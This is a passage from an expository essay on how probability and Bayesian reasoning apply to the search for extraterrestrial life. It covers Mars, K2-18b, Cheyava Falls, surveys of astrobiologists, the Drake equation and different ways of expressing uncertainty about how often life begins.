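Suppose the host of the lottery programme asks the winner about her next-door neighbour's ticket and learns that it won too. The programme doesn't choose guests based on their neighbours' results, so the neighbour's win is as informative as a win by any randomly chosen ticket.

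### The calculation for Mars

Spiegel and Turner suppose that Mars became suitable for life 0.5 billion years after it formed, and that life arose there within the next 0.5 billion years. They assume that the abiogenesis rate λ was the same on both planets and that the two origins were independent. In their optimistic case for Earth, the likelihood is then

L(λ) = (1 − e^(−0.5λ)) × (1 − e^(−0.2λ)) ÷ (1 − e^(−3λ)).

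The first bracket is for Mars and the rest is for Earth. The Earth part never falls below 1/15, however low the rate λ, because it is conditional on life having begun in time for us to evolve. The Mars part has no such condition, so it keeps shrinking as λ does. At a rate of 10^−11 per billion years, the probability of Martian life is only 5 in a trillion.

Spiegel and Turner made this calculation for a log-uniform prior with a lower limit of 0.001. The table extends it to two other priors and shows the chance that λ is below 1 per billion years.

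| Prior | Range of λ | Early life on Earth only | Independent life on Mars too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 10^−3 to 10^3 | 9% | 1% |
| Log-uniform | 10^−22 to 10^3 | 38% | 1% |
| Inverse | 10^−3 to 10^3 | 99.4% | 45% |

With Mars included, the lower limit of the log-uniform prior hardly matters, because the evidence makes very low rates improbable. Even someone who started with the inverse prior, and so was almost sure that life starts slowly, would end up nearly undecided.

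This result depends on the assumption of a shared rate, which limits how widely it applies. If something unusual about our solar system helped life start on both Earth and Mars, a second origin on Mars would not show that life is common around other stars.

### Would Martian life be independent?

If rocks thrown out by impacts carried living cells between Mars and Earth, life on the two planets would share one origin and count as only one independent example.

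Even a modest chance that life reached Mars from Earth would greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose there was a 10% chance that rocks from Earth would bring life to Mars. The probability of Martian life would then be at least 10% even if life almost never begins, so finding it could favour a high rate over a very low one by at most a factor of 10. This limit would not apply if we knew that the two origins were independent.

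If biologists had living Martian cells, they could test whether those cells shared an origin with life on Earth by comparing their genetic code with ours. But billion-year-old fossils are very unlikely to preserve genes, and nobody can read a genetic code from the light of a distant planet. Life around another star would probably have a separate origin anyway, because cells would have to survive a much longer journey between stars than between Mars and Earth.

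### The first life found may be unusual

Astronomers tend to discover the most conspicuous members of a class first. The first asteroid they found, Ceres, is the largest. 51 Pegasi b, found in 1995, is a gas giant that orbits its star in four days, and planets like it exist in only about 0.5% to 1% of planetary systems. In *The First Remotely Detected Biosignature May Not Be the Most Common*, Kopparapu (2026) argues that the same will probably happen with biosignatures, the observable features that life could produce.

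The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) studies a planet's atmosphere when the planet passes in front of its star and gases absorb some of the starlight. The signal is stronger if the planet is large and its atmosphere is made of light molecules, which extend further into space. Kopparapu compares a rocky planet like Earth with a sub-Neptune, a planet between Earth and Neptune in size, that has 2.6 times Earth's radius and an atmosphere of mostly hydrogen. If both orbit similar stars, the sub-Neptune's signal is stronger by a factor of about

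(2.6 ÷ 1) × (28 ÷ 2.3) ≈ 32,

where 28 and 2.3 are the average molecular masses of the two atmospheres. The signal-to-noise ratio falls in proportion to distance, so JWST could detect the sub-Neptune's biosignature 32 times as far away, in a volume of space 32³, or about 30,000, times as large. Inhabited sub-Neptunes could therefore be 30,000 times rarer than inhabited Earths and still be equally likely to provide the first detection. Allowing for the sub-Neptune's stronger gravity reduces the 32 to about 24, and the 30,000 to about 14,000.

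The bias should be weaker for the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a planned NASA space telescope that would image planets directly. Its ability to detect a planet depends largely on how far the planet appears from its star, and the atmosphere doesn't affect that distance.

Kopparapu's factor multiplies the number of inhabited sub-Neptunes, which may be zero. If astronomers did find life on one, the discovery would be good evidence that life can begin beyond Earth but poor evidence about where it usually begins, so it would not show that most life is on sub-Neptunes. Kopparapu adds that the atmospheres that are easiest to detect may also be the least familiar, which would make it harder to tell whether life had produced the signal.

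### Causes that nobody has listed

In 2006, the philosopher Kyle Stanford described the "problem of unconceived alternatives". Scientists often accept a theory after eliminating its rivals, but they can eliminate only the rivals they have thought of. In *Confidence of Life Detection*, Vickers, Cowie and colleagues apply this to astrobiology, where researchers can easily slip from "no known non-living process explains this" to "life probably caused it".

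Researchers have several times reported evidence of life that others later explained without it. In 1957, the astronomer William Sinton called plant life on Mars "extremely likely" because certain wavelengths were missing from the planet's light. Eight years later, other researchers traced the effect to deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in Earth's own atmosphere. In 1996, a team studying the Martian meteorite ALH84001 accepted that non-living processes could explain each of its features separately, but argued that only life explained all of them well. Later work found non-living explanations for the whole set, most recently reactions between water and rock. Some geologists count 3.7-billion-year-old layered structures in Greenland among the earliest evidence of life. Their discoverers ruled out a non-living explanation, and still defend that view, but other researchers proposed one two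 years later.

Bayes's theorem shows why this matters so much. The probability of the signal without life has two parts:

P(signal, given no life) ≈ P(from known causes) + P(from causes nobody has listed).

Suppose a planet has a 10% chance of having life, and half of all planets with life have a certain gas in their atmospheres. Known non-living processes produce the gas on one lifeless planet in a thousand. If astronomers detect the gas, the probability that the planet has life depends mostly on how often unknown non-living processes produce it.

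| Share of lifeless planets where unlisted causes produce the gas | Bayes factor for life | Probability of life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 98% |
| 1% | 45 | 83% |
| 5% | 9.8 | 52% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 22% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 10% |

Ruling out the known causes hardly helps. In the 5% row, eliminating all of them would raise the probability of life only from 52.1% to 52.6%. A better telescope would not help much either, unless its data narrowed down what else could be producing the gas.

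Nobody knows which row of the table is right. Vickers and colleagues object to choosing 50% just because one has no idea, since that number would describe only the chooser's opinion. They think the answer depends on how thoroughly scientists have searched for non-living explanations, and that for most biosignatures the search has barely begun.

The best candidate for a sign of life may be oxygen together with methane. On Earth, oxygen destroys methane within about ten years, so something has to keep replacing the methane. In *Habitable Worlds Observatory (HWO)*, Arney, Parenteau and colleagues (2026) write that no plausible non-living process would supply enough methane on a planet with abundant oxygen. Vickers and colleagues reply that such claims may reflect what scientists currently know more than what is possible.

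Their caution is justified, but it can go too far. They chose their examples as warnings, so we can't use them to estimate how often such claims fail. Stanford himself accepts that scientists are often right to think they have considered every plausible explanation. Research can also shorten the list of alternatives. Arney and colleagues report that comparisons between computer models have ruled out many of the ways starlight was thought to produce oxygen without life. So we can reasonably worry less about unlisted causes for a well-studied pair of gases than for a gas few people have investigated.

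### Thousands of detections might not be enough

Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, shows that finding the same signal on many planets might not confirm alien life, even with an instrument that never misses a signal or reports a false one. This is because of confounders, non-living processes that produce the same signal as life.

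Let f be the share of planets where life produces the signal, and C the chance that a confounder produces it on any given planet. A planet tests positive unless both are absent, so

P(positive) = 1 − (1 − f)(1 − C).

Swapping f and C leaves this formula unchanged, so a count of positive planets can't tell us which of the two is responsible. Kipping gives both a uniform prior, on the grounds that nobody knows how common either is. If all N planets in a survey test positive, the Bayes factor for some life over none is

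1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1).

This sum grows slowly. For 25 planets, roughly the number astronomers hope to study with the Habitable Worlds Observatory, it is only 3.9. It reaches 10, Kipping's threshold for strong evidence, at 12,366 planets, all of which must test positive. With two other priors also meant to express ignorance, the survey would need about 44 trillion and 67 trillion planets.

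The numbers are so large because a uniform prior allows C to be very close to 1, in which case we should expect a long run of positives even without life. If astronomers could be sure that C was below 0.9, 14 planets would be enough. They would need 83 if the limit were 0.99, and 461 if it were 0.999. Kipping doubts that anyone could justify one of these limits over another.

But a uniform prior isn't neutral either, because its mean implies that confounders produce the signal on half of all planets. Kipping acknowledges the related problem that, under his uniform priors, a survey of 25 planets has only about a 0.14% chance of finding no signals. Someone with a good physical reason to think that confounders are uncommon would need far fewer planets than he calculates. His result is most convincing as a demonstration that repeated detections can't replace an understanding of how lifeless planets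 might produce the signal.

### Comparing two groups of planets

Medical researchers deal with confounders by using a control group. Astronomers could compare mild planets with ones too hot for life, but Kipping points out that hot planets have different chemistry and so probably different confounders. He proposes comparing two groups in which confounders are equally common but life is more common in one. Neither group has to be lifeless.

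Suppose each group has 12 planets, and the signal appears on eight in the first group and none in the second. Kipping's formulas give odds of about 18 to 1 in favour of life, because a shared confounder would be unlikely to produce such an uneven result. If astronomers treated the same 24 planets as a single group, the eight positives would be slight evidence against life, with a Bayes factor of 0.44.

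With 12 planets in each group, there are 13 × 13 = 169 possible pairs of results. Kipping finds that 40 of them, or 24%, would be strong evidence for life. With 76 planets in total, at least half would be. The possible results are not equally likely, so these percentages are not chances of success.

The method also fails if life is equally common in both groups, and it is hard to find a difference that affects life without affecting confounders. Kipping tentatively suggests comparing planets that are alone in their star's habitable zone, the region where a planet could have liquid water on its surface, with planets that share the zone with a neighbour. If rocks carry life between neighbouring planets, life should be more common in the second group, so the same transfer that would weaken the evidence from Mars would help here. But Kipping admits that astronomers could misclassify planets by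 overlooking a neighbour or misjudging the zone's limits, and that there may be too few suitable systems nearby.

### What an empty survey would show

A search that finds nothing is easier to interpret in one respect, because confounders can only add signals and so can't explain their absence.

If a share η of planets has observable signs of life, the chance that N randomly chosen planets all lack them is (1 − η)^N. To have a probability c of finding at least one planet with signs of life, astronomers therefore need to examine

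N = log(1 − c) ÷ log(1 − η)

planets. The next table gives the results for c = 95%.

| Share of planets with observable life, η | Planets needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Arney and colleagues say that surveying 25 planets would be enough to find life if 10% of such planets have observable life, but that number is rounded, since 25 planets give a 93% chance of finding at least one example. If a survey of 25 planets found nothing, astronomers could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 11% of such planets have observable life. This would be the first measured upper limit on that share.

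An empty survey would tell us very little about whether life is rare or extremely rare. A survey of 25 planets has a 97.5% chance of finding nothing if one planet in a thousand has observable life, and an almost 100% chance if one in a billion does. Kipping calculates that, with uniform priors, nine planets without a signal would be strong evidence that life produces the signal on none of the planets. But the alternative in that calculation is a prior under which life very likely produces the signal on more than 10% of planets, so the result doesn't rule out rare life.

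A planet may also have life that we cannot detect from a distance. For about a billion years, Earth's air may have had as little as 0.1% of its present oxygen, and so little methane that a distant telescope might miss it. Arney and colleagues think that ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light, may have been the only sign of life visible from afar. Observers whose telescope could not detect ultraviolet light might have concluded that Earth was lifeless. Kopparapu warns that if JWST finds no life on the planets it can study best, that result will apply only to those planets.

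### K2-18b

Kopparapu expects early claims of life to come from planets like K2-18b, a sub-Neptune about 124 light years away. In April 2025, Nikku Madhusudhan and colleagues reported that JWST had possibly detected dimethyl sulfide (DMS), dimethyl disulfide (DMDS), or both there. On Earth, most DMS comes from living things, especially marine plankton. The finding was described in a press release as the "strongest hints yet" of life beyond the solar system.

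Astronomers still have to establish that the gas is there. The original signal was about 3 sigma, meaning noise alone would produce one that strong less than 1% of the time. Astronomy's *New study revisits signs of life on K2-18 b* reports that an independent analysis got about 2.7 sigma, well short of the 5 sigma scientists usually require.

Even a real signal might come from a molecule other than DMS. *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets* (2026) tested many molecules against five versions of the planet's spectrum. Only DMS, diethyl sulfide and chloroethane passed its threshold in all five. The lowest Bayes factor for each was between 8 and 9, so the spectra provide no good reason to choose DMS over the other two.

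Scientists also disagree about what kind of planet K2-18b is. *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes* (2026) notes that the planet's density is consistent with an ocean of molten rock beneath a thick layer of hydrogen, and that researchers dispute whether it could have an ocean of water. *A Hycean Interpretation of K2-18b Supported by Photochemical Atmospheric Compositional* (2026) defends the water ocean. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) cites an estimate that life there would have to be about 20 times as productive as life on Earth to keep DMS at a detectable level. Researchers have also proposed ways for DMS to form without life.

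In May 2026, Kopparapu concluded that methane was firmly detected and carbon dioxide was likely present, but that the evidence was not yet convincing for any sulfur gas associated with life, such as DMS. Researchers therefore have to establish that DMS is present before unlisted causes of it become a problem.

### Cheyava Falls and the survey of astrobiologists

The second major claim of 2025 concerned a rock on Mars called Cheyava Falls, which NASA's Perseverance rover had sampled the year before. The rock has "leopard spots", rings of minerals that microbes often produce on Earth. In September 2025, NASA announced that the sample contained a potential biosignature, and its administrator, Sean Duffy, called this the closest we had ever come to discovering life on Mars.

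The spots certainly exist. The dispute is about what made them, so unlisted causes matter immediately. The rover has examined the rock up close, which is impossible with K2-18b, but the sample is still on Mars and can't be studied with the more powerful instruments in laboratories on Earth.

Vickers, Cowie and colleagues, in *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, surveyed astrobiologists shortly after each announcement, once about K2-18b and once about Mars. They asked for responses to the statement that scientists had "probably" found extraterrestrial life there. They emailed 1,270 people each time and received 496 replies about K2-18b and 424 about Mars.

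| Response | K2-18b | Cheyava Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or strongly agree | 6.6% | 15.1% |
| Neutral | 28.0% | 40.3% |
| Disagree | 30.2% | 33.5% |
| Strongly disagree | 35.1% | 11.1% |

Few astrobiologists accepted either claim, but far fewer firmly rejected the Martian one than the other. In ScienceAlert's *We Surveyed Scientists About Aliens. Their Answers Were Revealing* (2026), Vickers suggests that one reason may be the difference in evidence, since scientists can study a rock in much greater detail than a distant atmosphere.

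Vickers and colleagues also converted the answers into degrees of belief, counting "strongly disagree" as 5%, "neutral" as 50% and so on. The average was 28.4% for K2-18b and 40.8% for Mars. Other conversions gave averages of 25.5% to 34.3% for K2-18b and 39.4% to 43.8% for Mars.

These averages probably overstate what astrobiologists believe. Neutral answers account for about half of each average, and some people may have chosen "neutral" to avoid guessing. Without those answers, the averages fall to about 20% and 35%. Counting every "strongly disagree" as 5% also overstates the belief of anyone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand. The comparison between the two cases is more reliable because the same method produced both figures.

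Vickers and colleagues also object to Duffy's statement. If the spots turn out to have nothing to do with life, the discovery will not have brought anyone close to finding life on Mars.

The Martian claim is easier to investigate, but it might be less informative about how often life begins. If microbes made the spots, they could have shared an origin with life on Earth, and scientists might never be able to tell from an ancient rock whether they did. Life on K2-18b would almost certainly have had a separate origin, but nobody can collect a sample there.

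## Stating confidence when the probability of life is unknown

No second example of life has been confirmed, so people who are confident that alien life exists usually point to the number of places where it could be. Hughes (2026), in *Most experts now believe aliens exist. Here's what convinced them*, writes that the observable universe has about 100 sextillion (10^23) stars and that, with so many, intelligent life elsewhere feels "almost inevitable".

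### Many planets and an unknown probability

If N planets each have an independent chance p of producing life, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np).

The answer depends on the product of N and p. Astronomers know N to within a factor of about ten, but nobody knows p.

In *Do aliens exist?*, the philosopher Peter Vickers supposes that the universe has 100 billion billion (10^20) habitable worlds. Even a pessimist who gives each world only one chance in a billion billion of having life should then expect about 100 with life. The arithmetic is right, but a pessimist could also choose one chance in 10^30. The chance of finding life on any of those worlds would then be 1 in 10 billion, and the number of worlds gives us no reason to prefer the first estimate to the second. The argument works only if we have grounds for thinking that each world's chance of having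 life is not far below 1 in 10^20.

The philosopher Roy Mash made this criticism about intelligent life in 1993, and Cowie (2025) restates it for life in general in *Optimism in the Search for Extraterrestrial Life?*. Some people supply the missing step by assuming that Earth is typical, but Cowie points out that the same assumption would let us conclude that shoelaces are widespread in the Galaxy.

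Since Mash wrote, astronomers have learned that the Galaxy has billions of planets, that Mars once had liquid water, and that the elements of living things are common in space. Cowie replies that water and these elements are also necessary for spaghetti bolognese. If we know only that a few of the conditions for something are met, we can't infer that it is likely to exist. He compares the situation to holding 100 billion lottery tickets. You should still expect to lose if the winning number could be anything from 1 to 10^1000.

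Astronomers could find a lower limit for p by examining many suitable planets and counting the ones with life, or chemists could find one by working out how life begins and calculating how often it would happen, but neither is possible yet. Cowie adds that existing models of life's origin tend to require finely tuned conditions, and he cites estimates as low as 10 to the minus hundreds or thousands for life forming from random combinations of its ingredients. Those estimates are a poor guide to p, because life may have formed by a much less random process, but they show that we can't rule out a tiny p just by counting planets.

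Another reply is that life is too intricate to be a fluke. If you threw a pack of cards in the air and they landed spelling your name, you would suspect a hidden cause. Cowie answers that p could be very low even if life was not a fluke. For example, if a random process had a 10^−300 chance of producing life, and the laws of chemistry made life 10^250 times more likely than that, p would still be only 10^−50.

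### The Galaxy, the observable universe and beyond

People often ask whether aliens exist without saying where. Our Galaxy has about 3 × 10^11 stars. The observable universe, the region whose light has had time to reach us, has about 2 × 10^22 by one estimate, and space may continue far beyond it, perhaps forever. The table shows the chance of life elsewhere for three values of p, which here is the chance per star.

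| Chance per star | In the Galaxy | In the observable universe | In an infinite universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−9 | Practically certain | Practically certain | Certain |
| 10^−15 | 0.03% | Practically certain | Certain |
| 10^−25 | 3 in 100 trillion | 0.2% | Certain |

Two people who agree that p is 10^−15 can therefore disagree about whether we are alone, if one means in the Galaxy and the other means in the observable universe. In an infinite universe with similar conditions everywhere, any chance above zero guarantees that life exists elsewhere. Lacki (2016) remarks in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* that this is of little use to us if our nearest neighbours are too far away for us ever to see. Cowie's criticism is about the Galaxy, where astronomers would have a reasonable chance of finding life only if it were fairly common.

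### A lower limit from our own existence

Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, try to supply the missing limit. Let n be the expected number of civilizations now sending detectable signals in the observable universe, including ours. The chance that there is at least one is

1 − e^(−n).

If n were below 0.051, this chance would be less than 5%, so such values can be rejected with 95% confidence. The Galaxy has only about one in 67 billion of the stars, so the lower limit on n for the Galaxy is about 8 × 10^−13.

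They justify counting our existence as evidence with Whitmire's argument against Carter, which is disputed. But their formula requires less than Whitmire's argument does. He asks how likely the early Earth was to produce life, while they ask how likely it was that any planet in the observable universe would have a civilization. Their likelihood has the same form as the one in the rule that Brewer and colleagues call FIC, so someone who rejects Whitmire's reasoning could still accept their formula.

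The choice of region is a more serious problem. Baak and Snoek say the limit should include all available stars, out to the edge of the observable universe. That edge marks how far we can see, and we have no reason to think that stars stop there. Observers beyond it would also find that they exist. If the whole universe has a million times as many stars as the part we can see, the limit on n for our part falls by a factor of a million. In an infinite universe, our existence shows only that the chance is above zero.

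Even if we accept the limit, it gives little support to the argument from large numbers. Given that at least one civilization exists, the chance that there is a second is

(1 − (1 + n)e^(−n)) ÷ (1 − e^(−n)).

If the number of civilizations follows a Poisson distribution with mean n, the probability that another civilization exists, given that ours does, is 42% when n is 1. Baak and Snoek use this value of n as a baseline because we have observed one civilization. At their lower limit for n, 0.051, the probability is 2.5%.

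### The Drake equation

In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake broke the number of civilizations in the Galaxy into factors that people could estimate separately:

n = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

The next table explains the factors and gives the ranges that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, use for them.

| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R | Stars formed in the Galaxy each year | 1 to 100 |
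| f_p | Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| n_e | Suitable planets for each such star | 0.1 to 1 |
| f_l | Share of suitable planets where life starts | Almost 0 to 1 |
| f_i | Share of those where intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
| f_c | Share of those that produce detectable signals | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which the signals last | 100 to 10 billion |

The traditional method is to guess a value for each factor and multiply the guesses. Someone who chooses 10, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 10,000 years gets 125 civilizations. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between estimates like this and our not having found any sign of other civilizations.

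Sandberg and colleagues think the conflict comes from treating guesses as known values. One of their examples multiplies nine factors to get the chance of a civilization at each of 100 billion stars, and each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each factor gives 100 civilizations and a chance of only about 4 in 10^44 that the Galaxy is empty. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the Galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because sometimes several factors are low together and their product is far below the product of the best guesses.

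A single factor can have the same effect if it is uncertain enough. Suppose there are 10 billion suitable planets in the Galaxy besides Earth, and we want to know how many have life. The only unknown is f, the share where life starts, and we consider every power of ten from 10^−20 to 1 equally probable. The average value of f is

1 ÷ (20 × ln 10) ≈ 0.022.

Averaged over the whole range of probabilities, the chance that the Galaxy is otherwise lifeless is about 49%. It is this high because half of the range, on a logarithmic scale, is below 10^−10, where we should expect fewer than one planet with life. Using only the mean probability would make an otherwise lifeless Galaxy seem impossible, since multiplying the mean by the number of planets gives about 220 million with life.

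Both results are correct, because an average can be high even when the most likely outcome is nothing. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning a million dollars has an average payout of $10,000, but its owner will probably win nothing. Similarly, about 90% of the average value of f comes from the possibility that life starts on more than a tenth of the planets.

### How much the inputs matter

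With the ranges in the table, Sandberg and colleagues find a 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, counting us as alone if the expected number of civilizations is below one. When they instead draw each factor at random from published estimates, the chances are about 30% and 10%. With either method, we should not be very surprised to find no sign of other civilizations. Taking the lack of any detection into account raises the first pair of figures to 53–99.6% for the Galaxy and 39–85% for the observable universe, depending on how easily we would have noticed other civilizations.

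Nearly all of the uncertainty about how many civilizations the observable universe contains comes from f_l, the fraction of suitable planets on which life starts. If f_l were at least 1%, we should expect more than 6,000 civilizations even with every other factor at the bottom of its range. The 38% figure requires life to start on far fewer than 1% of suitable planets.

Sandberg and colleagues allow for this by giving the rate at which life starts a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. This puts about half of the probability on life starting on most suitable planets, and much of the rest on it starting on almost none. The result depends heavily on this spread. Baak and Snoek repeated the calculation and got 26% for the observable universe instead of 38%, probably because they measured the spread of 50 in natural logarithms, which makes it only about 22 powers of ten. A rough calculation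 gives 39% with the wider spread and 26% with the narrower one. Chemists have no measurement that we could use to choose between them.

Critics can also object that greater uncertainty about f_l mostly makes life seem less likely. The factor can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily close to zero, so widening its range adds mainly low values. If a chemist discovers another way that life might begin, for example, f_l can only go up. But someone who treats the discovery as another source of uncertainty, and widens the range, would wrongly conclude that we are more likely to be alone.

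This is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but it doesn't justify the traditional method. The Fermi paradox arises only if we can be confident that none of the factors is extremely small, and nobody has grounds for that confidence about f_l. Sandberg and colleagues' calculation is more convincing as an argument against being sure that other civilizations exist than as an estimate of how likely we are to be alone.

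When Baak and Snoek apply their lower limit to their own version of the calculation, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe falls from 26% to 2.4%, and they conclude that we are probably not alone. The chance that we are alone in the Galaxy falls only from 48% to 32%. The first figure falls so much because the limit excludes the very low values of f_l that made us likely to be alone. If there are many more stars beyond the observable universe, those values are still possible, and the 2.4% is too low.

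### Giving one number

Someone who has no idea whether life exists elsewhere could say 50%. The best argument for giving a single number is that it helps people decide whether to build a telescope, because they can compare its likely benefits with its cost. Other people can also check later whether someone's numbers tended to be right.

In *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, Wilcox (2019) defends dividing our confidence equally among possibilities when we have no reason to prefer any of them. He appeals to the intuition that we should be less confident in each possibility when there are more of them. For example, a detective who knows nothing about the suspects should be less sure that the butler did it if there are 1,000 suspects than if there are two.

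This works for suspects because the detective can count them. It is much less clear what to count when we ask about life, as Kukla's argument about dividing up the planets showed. *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton 2008) discusses a version of this problem in which a glass holds a mixture of water and wine, and we know only that there is at most twice as much of one as of the other. If we treat every ratio of water to wine from 1/2 to 2 as equally probable, the chance that there is more wine than water is 1/3. If we instead treat every ratio of wine to water as equally probable, the chance is 2/3. The two descriptions are symmetrical, so we can't choose one as more natural.

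A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A coin that has landed heads in half of 10,000 tosses has a 50% chance of landing heads next time. Someone who says alien life has a 50% chance of existing is giving the same number without comparable data.

### Spreading probability over a wide range

A wide distribution, like the log-uniform prior for λ, at least shows that the answer could be off by many powers of ten, but it needs a lower limit. Lacki considers the smallest limit that physics might justify. The observable universe has at most about e^(3 × 10^122) possible configurations, so the chance of intelligence on a planet might have as many as 10^122 zeros after the decimal point. We would expect other intelligent life in the observable universe for only about 21 of the roughly 10^122 powers of ten in this range. A log-uniform prior over the whole range would therefore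 make us almost certain that we are alone.

Being nearly certain that we are alone would prevent us from learning otherwise. Lacki imagines a survey of 10 billion planets that reports one with intelligent life and has only a 1 in 10 billion chance of a glitch. Even if our prior for the probability of intelligent life went down only to 10^(−10^100), we would give the detection about a 10^−90 chance of being right and dismiss it as a glitch.

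Lacki proposes the log log prior. Suppose intelligence needs some number of independent conditions, each with a 1 in 2 chance of being met. With 10 conditions, the probability of intelligence is about 1 in 1,000, and with 100 it is about 10^−30. If we don't know the number of conditions even to the nearest power of ten, we can give each tenfold range of that number the same probability, so that 1 to 10 conditions is as likely as 10 to 100, or 100 to 1,000.

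The observable universe has about 5 × 10^20 rocky planets, so we should expect company if there are fewer than about 69 conditions, since 2^69 is about 6 × 10^20. Lacki sets the upper limit using the number of possible genomes of about 3 billion letters, roughly the length of ours. Each letter is worth two yes-or-no conditions, which makes 6 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the share of the range that gives us company is

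log 69 ÷ log 6,000,000,000 ≈ 19%.

Lacki's slightly different formula gives 18%. Someone with this kind of prior can learn from a detection. For a version of his survey with the extreme lower limit of 10^(−10^100), his formula gives the detection about a 95% chance of being right if the chance of a glitch is 1 in 100,000, and about a 15% chance if the chance of a glitch is 1 in 1,000.

The log log prior still depends on what we think could matter. If every detail of the observable universe might be relevant, the chance that we are not alone falls to 1.4%. If only the basic shapes of proteins matter and there are vastly more places for intelligence to arise, it rises to 47%. This range is much smaller than log-uniform priors allow, which is an advantage. But it is a guess that the conditions are independent and about equally demanding, and Lacki says we should not be confident that we are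 alone.

### Norton's objection to spread-out priors

Norton thinks that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. The probabilities of a claim and its opposite must add up to 1, so giving one a low probability means giving the other a high one. *Cosmic Confusions* (Norton, 2010) argues that using a low probability to represent ignorance therefore confuses having no evidence for a claim with having evidence against it.

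If we use a log-uniform prior from 10^−100 to 1, we become 80% confident that the chance of life on a planet is below 10^−20. A chemist might reach the same conclusion after showing that most routes to life are blocked. Here, our confidence comes entirely from including more powers of ten below 10^−20 than above it. Norton calls this mistake the inductive disjunctive fallacy, in which we treat many possibilities we know nothing about as strong support for the claim that one of them is true.

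Norton gives a counterexample to the common Bayesian reply that the prior will matter less and less as evidence comes in. Someone arbitrarily gives one value of an unknown quantity a prior of 0.00095 and another a prior of 0.00005. Evidence then eliminates every other value but doesn't favor either of these two. The person is now 95% sure of the first, purely because of the arbitrary choice of priors. This is close to our situation with the abiogenesis rate, since we can't use life's early start to distinguish a very low rate from an extremely low one.

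Norton instead gives every claim that the evidence leaves completely open the same degree of support, which is not a probability. "The chance of life is below 10^−20" and "the chance of life is above 10^−20" would both get this value, and so would any narrower claim. This represents ignorance more faithfully, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two telescopes. It also applies only to complete ignorance, and we know some things about life, including that it can start from non-living matter.

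### Using a range of probabilities

An imprecise credence is a degree of belief represented by a set of probabilities instead of a single probability. It is like a committee whose members have different priors. If they all think that life on Mars is more likely than a civilization on Mars, the committee can say so. If their probabilities for life elsewhere in the Galaxy run from 1% to 99%, the committee reports that range.

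Using a set of probabilities lets us distinguish a well-tested coin, which has a 50% probability of heads, from a question about which we know almost nothing. It also prevents us from drawing conclusions that depend on one arbitrary prior. Norton objects that a set of probabilities only imitates ignorance, since in each member of the set a low probability for a claim still means a high probability for its opposite. But this objection seems less serious if we assert only what holds for every member.

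A bigger problem is that evidence hardly changes very wide ranges. The table shows how a committee responds to evidence that favours a fast origin of life by 13 to 1, Kipping's figure for life's early start.

| Range before the evidence | Range after |
|---|---|
| 10% to 90% | 59% to 99% |
| 0.1% to 99.9% | 1.3% to 99.99% |
| 1 in a trillion to 99.9% | 13 in a trillion to 99.99% |
| Everything between 0 and 1 | Everything between 0 and 1 |

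In the last row, every member of the committee has revised their probability, but the range is the same. For any probability above zero, some member started low enough to end up there. Stronger evidence would have the same result, as long as it doesn't rule out either hypothesis. We can avoid this by excluding the most extreme priors, but then we need a reason to put the limit in one place rather than another, which is the same problem the argument from large numbers had.

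Vickers and colleagues faced a similar difficulty in considering how likely a biosignature would be without life. Researchers could survey experts to set a range for this probability, but if an expert replied that nobody could know without more research, they would have to record that answer as the full range from 0 to 1.

### Suspending judgement

We could also decline to give a number or a range. This is the most natural response when we have no good reason to choose one, and it avoids implying knowledge we don't have. Cowie, for example, concludes that confidence in abundant life is not clearly justified, which is different from saying that life is rare.

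Even if we decline to estimate the probability of extraterrestrial life, we still have to decide whether to search for it. Cowie suggests that investing heavily in a search would be irrational without reasonable confidence of finding something. This seems too strict, because a search with a 5% chance of success could be worthwhile if the discovery mattered enough, and we would also learn something from a survey that found nothing. But someone who refuses to say whether the chance is closer to 5% or one in a trillion can't make this argument.

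It makes more sense to suspend judgement about p, the probability of life, than about everything, because we still know some things without knowing p. Life can't be less likely in the observable universe than in our Galaxy, and intelligent life can't be more likely than life in general. We also know how finding a second origin of life on Mars would change our estimates, even if we can't say how probable a second origin is.

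### Separating likelihood from confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses one set of terms for how likely something is, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and another for how much confidence we should have in a statement. This lets it give a probability while acknowledging how little evidence supports it. For example, if two forecasters both say there is a 70% chance of rain, one based on decades of records and the other on a hunch, we should have much more confidence in the first forecast.

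Vickers and colleagues propose that astrobiologists use the system's confidence rating when someone reports a sign of life. A committee would separately judge the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree, then combine the two judgments into a rating, such as low or high confidence.

They prefer this to a seven-step scale that Green and colleagues proposed in 2021. A discovery reaches the fourth step when researchers have shown that all known non-living explanations are implausible. This could justify great confidence if scientists have searched for such explanations for decades, but hardly any if they have just begun.

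The IPCC system also lets a committee say that it is too early to judge. When geologists first announced the layered structures in Greenland, no one else had had time to examine the claim, so a committee could not have rated how far scientists agreed. Once the dispute had begun, the committee could have reported low confidence.

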